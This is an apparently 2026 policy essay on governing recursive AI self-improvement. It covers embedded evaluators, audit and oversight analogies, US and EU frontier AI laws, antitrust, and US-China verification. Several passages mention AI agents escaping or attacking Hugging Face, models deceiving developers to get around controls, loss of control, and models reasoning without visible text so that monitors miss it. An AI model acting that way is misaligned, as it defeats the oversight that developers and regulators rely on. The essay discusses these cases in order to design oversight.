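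Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to everyone else. For a safety threshold, the regulator's copy matters most, because a regulator with only the public version of the November report would have to decide whether to block a training run based on the part of the evidence that METR itself considered weaker. In an earlier post, thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the whole report without making it public.

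### Banks, accountants and aircraft

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Some evidence suggests that such supervision works. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that American banks that received more attention from supervisors took less risk without growing more slowly.

However, having examiners on site is not enough by itself. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades, although a federal regulator had around 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information about the trades from them. Supervisors had found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that its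 staff had not acted forcefully enough.

Bank supervisors also have advantages that METR lacks. They work for the government, the law requires banks to answer them, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

Auditors paid by the companies they audit can fail to expose problems, as happened in accounting. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed the company's losses and debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, made them rotate the partners in charge, and created a board to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers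 and auditors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat separated the effect of payment from other causes. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles when the true share was 59%. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

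METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment. OpenAI has compensated other outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures. But both developers still choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill can lose the access its research depends on, a pressure that assigning evaluators at random would remove.

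The US aviation regulator lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, and airliners became extremely safe under this system. But it failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had given the plane's flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and key officials at the regulator did not learn how much it had changed. Congressional investigators found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator had known of problems and not reported them.

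A regulator of AI would probably have to delegate too, because developers have the computers, the staff and the unreleased models. The 737 MAX suggests that delegation is most dangerous when a product changes after it has been evaluated. A developer can keep training a model after its evaluation, or give it access to more systems, so that it is no longer the product that was approved. The regulator has to learn of such changes from someone whose career does not depend on the launch.

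### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal reports, test results and incident records.

A small team of evaluators can detect common problems fairly reliably by reading a random sample of records. Suppose Anthropic had 10,000 records of AI agents at work, and the team read 300 at random. If 1% of the records showed a broken safety rule, the team would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one record did, the chance would be 3%. The team will therefore probably miss a single serious event unless an employee or an automated search points to it, which is a practical reason for evaluators to have access to Slack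 and to staff.

The same few organisations also do most of this work. METR has a team inside Anthropic and an assignment at OpenAI, and it reviews risk reports, tests new models and investigates incidents. If its methods miss a risk, the checks on both companies could miss it. Evaluators who hold several developers' secrets also become targets for theft, and each attack gives developers a reason to share less. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

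It is also hard for an assessor to be both expert and independent. The people best able to judge a frontier developer's work have often worked for one, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, did at OpenAI. An assessor also has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it. Goodfire turned down an offer after OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites.

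METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February report in May and the August one in November. Anthropic gave METR more access between those two criticisms, so the first evidently did not end the relationship. But neither criticism stopped a release or a training run, so they don't show how Anthropic would react to one that did.

### Enforcing a bar without the power to block

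None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. METR and Apollo can persuade people inside the company or publish their findings, but publication is slow. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its threshold by 15 July, but the public didn't learn this until 5 November, 113 days later. That is longer than the longest waiting period Amodei initially suggests, so a developer could have finished the wait and started building the next model before anyone outside knew of the dispute.

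Financial auditors cannot halt a company's business either, but listed companies have to file audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign creates an immediate problem for the company. A threshold scheme could do the same by requiring a current, favourable opinion before a developer takes its next step. Evaluators would establish the facts, and the agency would decide whether the findings were good enough.

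This would make the evaluator's opinion far more worth influencing. Employees might speak less openly to someone whose report could delay their project by months, and managers might fight harder over scope and redactions. A private group that could hold up a multibillion-dollar product would also need to be accountable to someone for its mistakes, including needless refusals. These are good reasons to leave the final decision with a public body, but a public body can also wait too long, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisor did despite having the power to act.

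The rule that applies until the agency decides would therefore matter a great deal. A slow or timid agency would help a developer that may proceed unless the agency objects, but delay one that must wait for approval. Amodei's fifth principle gives the government only a power to block, so it seems to let developers proceed by default.

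## Turning voluntary commitments into law

Congress has passed no law that lets a federal agency block a training run or the internal use of a new model. The existing rules are a European regulation, a few state laws and a voluntary accord. They differ in what triggers a duty, which stage of a model's development or use it covers, who judges compliance, whether anyone can block a developer, and what the penalty is for a breach.

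### The rules that exist

The table also includes the 2025 versions of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. They would have set up a system of outside checks, but neither became law that year.

| Instrument | Trigger | Gate | Who judges | Can anyone block? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or one the European Commission designates | Release in the EU | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, the Commission can order a model off the market | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
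| EU code of practice | A company signs it | Mainly release, with checks during development | The company, supervised by the AI Office | Only the company, which promises not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Release and internal use | The company | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
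| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Release and internal use | The company, which reports to a state office | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | A developer asks for certification | Whatever the certifier covers | A private body that the state approves | No | Loss of the certificate and of the legal defence it gives against injury claims |
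| California AB 1405 | An auditor wants to do audits that state law requires | None | Auditors registered with the state | No | None for developers |
| White House Accord | A company signs it | Training and deployment | The company and an evaluator it works with | No | None |

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a bill now before Congress would move the Illinois, California and New York rules to the federal level.

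The California and New York laws most directly address internal use, where recursive self-improvement happens. Dean Ball notes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that both cover large-scale risks "resulting from internal use" of frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they review their risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they write, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

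This makes promises enforceable, but it also rewards vague ones. California could fine a company that broke a promise to stop once AI had doubled its rate of progress, but would have much more trouble proving that a company had failed to "strongly consider" a pause. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither state has a way to check proactively that developers follow their plans. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after SB 53's disclosure duties began, people argued online about whether the company had followed its own policy.

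The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%. The final law takes effect in January 2027. The original prohibition applied only at release, so a company could have used a model too risky to release to build the next one.

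The EU's law is stronger at the point of release. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. Companies can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and promise to keep developing, releasing or using a model only if its risk stays within that level. This is close to a safety threshold, but each company proposes its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

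The main gap for recursive self-improvement is that the EU's duties depend on a company placing the model on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point. If a company never released a model and only used it in-house to build the next one, that model would probably fall outside the law.

Definitions also determine which accidents a regulator hears about. Under the EU Act, an incident is serious if it leads to an outcome such as death, major property damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what must be reported may partly explain this.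 California has a similar gap. Some cases of a model deceiving its developer count as incidents even without harm, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, so that fine would work mainly by making the violation public.

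The White House Accord has no penalties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of checks:

- controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that hears from all of them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore comply while deciding for itself what is good enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord covers training, and according to The Western Journal, its signatories, who include Trump, also accepted that legislation based on the four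 layers could make sense later. Congress could cite that statement.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lori Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards that total, so a developer could not stay below the limit by shifting work out of pretraining. The duties increase with the size of the developer:

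- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer would also publish a safety framework, and an independent auditor would check every year that the company follows it.
- A very large developer would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is adequate.

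Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, emphasises that California enforces whatever framework a company writes, whereas under the FRONTIER bill an outsider would judge whether the biggest companies' frameworks are good enough. This outside review is the part of the bill closest to a safety threshold.

Separately from these audits, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This power covers all three gates. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, reports that a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. That is about 7% of a day's sales for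 the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, so the possible prison sentence of up to ten years for wilful violations might be the stronger deterrent.

However, the Secretary could use this power only in an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control. The government would have heard about an escape like the one in July. But the commentary objects that the government could learn a lot and still act only on large events.

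METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A Secretary who accepted both findings could hardly call the risk imminent. Under Amodei's fifth principle, an agency could still have stopped the next step if Anthropic's safety and security had not kept up.

### Other federal proposals

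The table puts the same questions, apart from penalties, to the main federal proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Gate | Who judges | Who can block, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | All three in an emergency; otherwise mainly audits and reports | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
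| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | Release | The Energy Department | The law itself, if a developer refuses testing |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and advanced AI in general | Release of superintelligence; development of advanced AI | A new federal agency | The law itself, permanently for superintelligence and temporarily for other advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI that could cause catastrophic harm | Any use of a working system | The Department of Homeland Security | The department, by ordering emergency action |
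| Amodei's outline | A frontier developer's new models | All three | Government agencies or licensed testers | The government, if the risk is unacceptable or safety has not kept up with capability |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the oldest of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, and a developer that released an advanced model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to undergo the tests but would not have to pass them. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Because the requirement applies only when a developer releases a model, a company could still use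 an untested model for its own research.

The Sanders–Casar bill sets a strict limit, but its definition of superintelligence could be hard to apply. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models arguably meet the first two, since AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would ban models now in use if any one criterion were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, a developer might comply by removing a single ability. The firm describes the permanent ban as a ban on release, so the temporary pause would do most to limit recursive self-improvement.

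Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower bill, which Crowell & Moring says would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. The bill's reach would depend on what "capable" means. Every frontier developer has models that can help people write better training code, which contributes to what Ball calls weak recursion.

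The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with what happens after something goes wrong. It would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). That would help contain a runaway model, but it would not give anyone time to study a new model before it started work on its successor.

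Amodei asked for wider government powers over AI as 2026 went on. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. By November he wanted its powers to cover training runs and internal use too. According to InfoCom, his outline would keep companies liable for harm they caused even if they had followed all the new rules. SB 813 would have done nearly the opposite by giving certified developers a defence in court. Keeping liability gives companies a reason to exceed the official standard when it is weak.

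Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory federal rules. OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and have it evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in order, without stating what each one requires first. For example, CAISI could not enforce a limit on how much AI speeds up research until it could measure the speed-up reliably and had access to each developer's data.

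That is a reason to start early, as Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress also recommend. They favour "low-regret" actions, which prepare the government to pace automated research if it ever needs to and have little downside if the danger proves exaggerated. Collecting data on how much research is speeding up would fit that description, but a 90-day waiting period would not, because it would delay developers whether or not the danger was real.

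### The Congress that sits from January

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again in a quite different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was part of the reason, since 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

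Those majorities are still too small for Democrats to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House with everyone voting, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

Trump might well veto a strict bill. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a May draft gave the government 90 days for the review, but that the signed order gives it 30, after the industry objected. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing event because he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). Since he found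 a voluntary 90-day review too slow, he is unlikely to welcome a compulsory 90-day waiting period.

The FRONTIER Act may have the best chance of passing because it began with bipartisan support, but that support is now in doubt. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues say Politico has since reported that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would override only less strict state AI laws, while the original would have replaced the state frontier laws.

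These changes bring the bill closer to Amodei's outline, which also treats federal law as a minimum that states can exceed. The rewritten bill could therefore be an early version of the test Charlie Bullock of LawAI proposed, in which Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports a strong federal bill. It would be a much better test if it also let the government act before a danger became imminent.

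Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it could take over some of their work. But more than two dozen representatives from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write bills. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, which makes it more important whether a federal law would override stricter state ones.

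### Thresholds in the statute or in an agency's rules

Legislators have to decide how much to put in the law itself. A number in a statute is clear, and an official cannot quietly change it to help or hurt a company, but it can quickly become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A law with a fixed limit of 10^26 would not cover the new model. Lawfare warns more broadly that today's legal definitions may not fit future AI models.

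Current approaches differ in who can update the thresholds. In California, the technology department recommends updates, but the legislature has to adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under FRONTIER, the responsible office at the Commerce Department could change the thresholds by rule.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's other tasks, which include licensing the verifiers, reviewing every incident report and defining a "substantial modification" to a model. A loose definition could let a developer keep training a model for months after its assessment without triggering a new one, but a strict definition could require more reassessments than the office had staff to review.

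American courts limit how much Congress can leave to an agency's discretion. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. If Congress merely told an agency to keep AI safe, a court might well overturn the agency's decision to stop a multibillion-dollar training run. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, argues that the authority must come from Congress and that a flexible agency must act quickly.

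A statute could explicitly state the agency's powers and the conditions for using them, but let the agency set the specific thresholds. Congress would decide, for example, that the agency may block internal deployment when AI has greatly accelerated a developer's research and the developer cannot show that people still control the results. The agency would decide how large an acceleration counts and what evidence is enough, and would have to publish its reasons when it changed either. This would give courts a clear grant of power to uphold, and Congress would not have to predict what the models of 2028 can do.

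### Who benefits from the rules, and who restrains the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, the startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone behind them. Compliance costs could shut out smaller developers even if nobody intended it. If the required staff, records and audits cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million.

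Most of the proposals exempt smaller companies, but a startup that outgrows the exemption must begin paying for compliance just as it is about to compete with the leaders. FRONTIER's tiers would ease this burden by adding duties in stages. The government could also pay for some of the testing, or let smaller developers reuse safety methods that an agency has already accepted.

Incumbents could also weaken the rules instead of using them to keep rivals out. Companies might lobby for easy standards or take their business to lenient verifiers. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. These reports could reveal a loss of independence but would not correct it. Exempting smaller firms does not address this form of capture, which would be more dangerous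 than the exclusion of rivals if the risks are as large as Amodei believes.

Le Pogam also worries about how the public would restrain the officials who can stop a model. A president could use the power to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised him, or to protect one run by a friend. Amodei's June essay addressed this. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he would limit the blocking power to the four kinds of risk in Anthropic's June framework, and would count one of them, automated research, only if it could speed up the other three. He also asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

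Recent events at the Commerce Department, whose head would have the power to halt a model under FRONTIER, suggest that such guarantees would matter. The New York Times reported that department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer they suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

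The bill places some limits on the Secretary. An order requires a written finding and expires unless the Secretary renews it, and courts must hear cases about it quickly. A law could also require the agency to publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed, and to report every refusal and approval to Congress. Approvals need review because a favoured company would never challenge its own approval in court. *Governing AI R&D* notes that approving models case by case may raise due process questions, so a refused developer would probably be entitled to some chance to answer the agency's concerns.

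Each of these protections takes time. If developers may proceed by default, a long appeal could leave a dangerous model in use. If they need approval first, the agency would need a deadline, or it could block a model by never deciding.

### Whether officials can write good standards yet

Ball doubted in February that policymakers could design effective safety standards. He expected advanced AI to change which standards are possible and which are desirable, and he thought officials writing them now would quite likely make safety and security worse. For instance, a rule requiring developers to monitor a model's written reasoning could tie them to that method after models had learned to reason without writing anything down.

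Ball prefers to have auditors verify that developers follow their own plans, as accountants do for listed companies. He estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. But financial auditors check accounts against common accounting rules, which a private body writes under the supervision of a government regulator. AI has no equivalent rules, so an auditor could pass both Anthropic for following its policy and OpenAI for following a much weaker one. Ball's analogy therefore implies that AI will eventually need shared standards, even if experts outside government write them first.

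The lack of good standards is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. An agency needs little theory to require incident reports, tight security around model weights or a waiting period, but much more to decide what rate of undetected sabotage is low enough. Congress could impose the simpler duties now and give the agency time to develop a safety bar with outside experts. Supporters of a ban would reply that companies would keep building stronger models in the meantime, and that nobody knows whether a reliable standard will be ready in time for the models that require it. Ball wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack makes his trust in the developers harder to share, but it does not show that officials would have written better rules.

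### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Antitrust law creates some of the pressure for legislation, because it is an obstacle to voluntary agreements between developers. The second step in Amodei's September plan was for developers to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A promise among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models by 90 days would look much like an agreement to restrict output, and customers could sue even if the government did not.

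Good intentions may not be a legal defence for restricting competition. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument, holding that companies cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who said that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

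Authorities have also acted against agreements that slowed technology. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers for jointly holding back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The carmakers were delaying technology the public wanted, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous. But a developer could not be sure a court would accept that difference, and some users would want the delayed models.

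Some forms of cooperation carry little legal risk. Competitors can jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. They can usually develop technical standards, such as a common test for whether a model can escape its environment, especially if each company is free to exceed them. The meetings on best practices under the White House Accord are probably low-risk too, as long as the companies don't discuss when to train or release their models. Each company can also slow down independently, as Anthropic has done, and hope that others follow.

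The government can also reduce companies' antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although that would not stop a private lawsuit. The Defense Production Act has allowed the president to sponsor voluntary agreements and given participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI safety, limited to agreements that an agency had approved and could end. Without such limits, the exemption could also cover deals to divide up customers or keep prices high.

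A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies could obey it without agreeing on anything with one another.

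## Agreements between states and how they could be verified

An American waiting period would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not their competitors in China. Opponents of pacing argue that a country slowing down alone would let a rival take the lead. Trump gave this reason for rejecting a slowdown on 14 September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

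### How long a lead would last

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each new American model delayed research by three months while Chinese developers carried on as before, that lead would be gone after two to four generations.

That is the worst case, because developers that keep working with older models while they wait lose only the time the new model would have saved.

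| If the new model were available at once, it would | Time lost in a 90-day wait | Waits that use up a 6-month lead | Waits that use up a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the research speed-up from 1.7 to 2 | 13.5 days | 13 | 27 |
| Double the pace of research | 45 days | 4 | 8 |
| Do all the research, which stops without it | 90 days | 2 | 4 |

While progress is gradual, a country could wait many times and keep most of its lead. Waiting would use up the lead fastest after a large jump in AI's ability to do research, which is when people most need the time.

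The table is also based on the assumption that Chinese developers make progress independently. If they partly depend on copying American models, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers. For example, if half of Chinese progress came from copying, a wait that delayed American developers by 90 days would delay Chinese developers by about 45. The American lead would then last for four to eight waits instead of two to four.

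Nobody knows precisely how large the lead is. According to Freedom Bunker, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index of model quality. OpenAI had released Astra about two months earlier, so by that measure the gap was much smaller than Amodei's figure. But a developer can raise its model's test scores by training it on a stronger model's answers, and may still be well behind on unfamiliar work. People familiar with OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any they had released. The important gap for recursive self-improvement is between the models that each side's researchers use internally, which outsiders cannot compare.

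### Ways to slow down without losing the lead

One reply to the objection is that the United States can slow China too. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. In a paper on the competition up to 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it.

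Greenblatt's formula for research labour and computing power gives a rough estimate of how much time the United States could gain from export controls. If the controls halved Chinese developers' computing power without affecting their research labour, their research would run at about 73% of its earlier pace. They would make just under nine months of progress in a year, so the United States would gain a little over three months, enough for one full 90-day wait. The gain could be larger, because the controls could also reduce research labour by limiting the chips available to run AI researchers.

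The Commerce Department's suspicions about Megaspeed suggest that chips have been getting past export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily argues that the controls have failed, citing DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which perform well at a much lower cost. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which American export rules would not cover.

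Better security would help because a developer that finished a model and then waited 90 days to use it would lose its lead if a rival stole the weights in the first week. The Indian Express notes that Amodei also wants measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Distillation is harder to prevent than theft, since anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers. Neither measure would slow Chinese developers' own research.

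### When a rival would also slow down

The strongest reason for China to slow down would be that it faces the same danger. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or to slow down. If only one races, it has an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both countries. If both race, the chance that either loses control rises to 30%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Let V be the amount a country gains by winning or loses by being beaten, and let L be the harm to each country if either loses control.

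- If L is less than 4V, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.
- If L is between 4V and 8V, each country prefers to slow down if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- If L is more than 8V, each country does better by slowing down, even alone.

Verification matters most when both governments want a slowdown but neither will risk being the only one to keep to it. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything places a very high value on winning, which makes racing more attractive at any given level of danger.

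The New Indian Express describes a fuller model of this kind, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that also accounts for how far apart the two sides are and whether there is really a prize to win. In one outcome, the leader slows down while the follower speeds up to close the gap. The model implies that the follower stops doing this if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chips are taken away. The newspaper's columnist complains that Amodei's first essay has three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

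Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government worries about losing control of AI. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, has said that AI could go beyond human control and that its development needs monitoring. This gives the two governments something to discuss, though it is far from a decision to slow down.

China's willingness to agree would also depend on the form of the limit. If both countries accepted waits of equal length, the leader would stay ahead, but under a shared ceiling on capability, the follower could catch up while the leader waited. China therefore has more reason to want a ceiling, and the United States has more reason to want equal waits.

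### Layers of verification

Each government would need a way to confirm that the other was keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and use. Some rely on features built into AI chips, some on equipment outside them, and others on people. Using several layers makes cheating harder, because a state that defeats one may still be caught by another. The table groups the main methods by what they could detect.

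| Method | What it could detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and data-centre inspection | Missing chips and large undeclared sites | Possible with existing technology, but no complete register exists |
| Monitoring of network traffic and power | A large training run that the owner has not declared | The parts exist, but nobody has proved a full system against a state that wants to cheat |
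| Repeating part of a declared run | False records of how a developer trained a model | Researchers have shown it on small models |
| Security features in chips | What a chip has run, and possibly where | Some chips have basic versions, which a state that owns the chips might defeat |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false declarations and the purpose of the work | Familiar from arms control, but no AI agreement provides for them |

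#### Counting chips and watching training runs

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much equipment. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 of them running for 90 days and would draw around 45 megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes use. Fewer chips would be needed with newer models, but satellite images and electricity records would still reveal many sites of this size.

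A register would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. Only a few companies can make such chips, so they could report each one as it leaves the factory. Inspectors would then check random samples. If 5% of the chips listed at a site were missing, a sample of 60 would give inspectors a 95% chance of noticing. But these checks would not detect chips that never entered the register, such as those sold before it began or made in a secret factory.

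Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions mostly work in smaller groups. A network tap, which is a device on the cables between servers, could therefore detect a large training run from its traffic without reading the contents. Power sensors could provide a separate check. If the jobs a company declares account for only 80% of the computing implied by its electricity use, the company would have to explain the rest. Detecting large runs becomes harder if developers learn to train large models across scattered groups of chips that communicate less.

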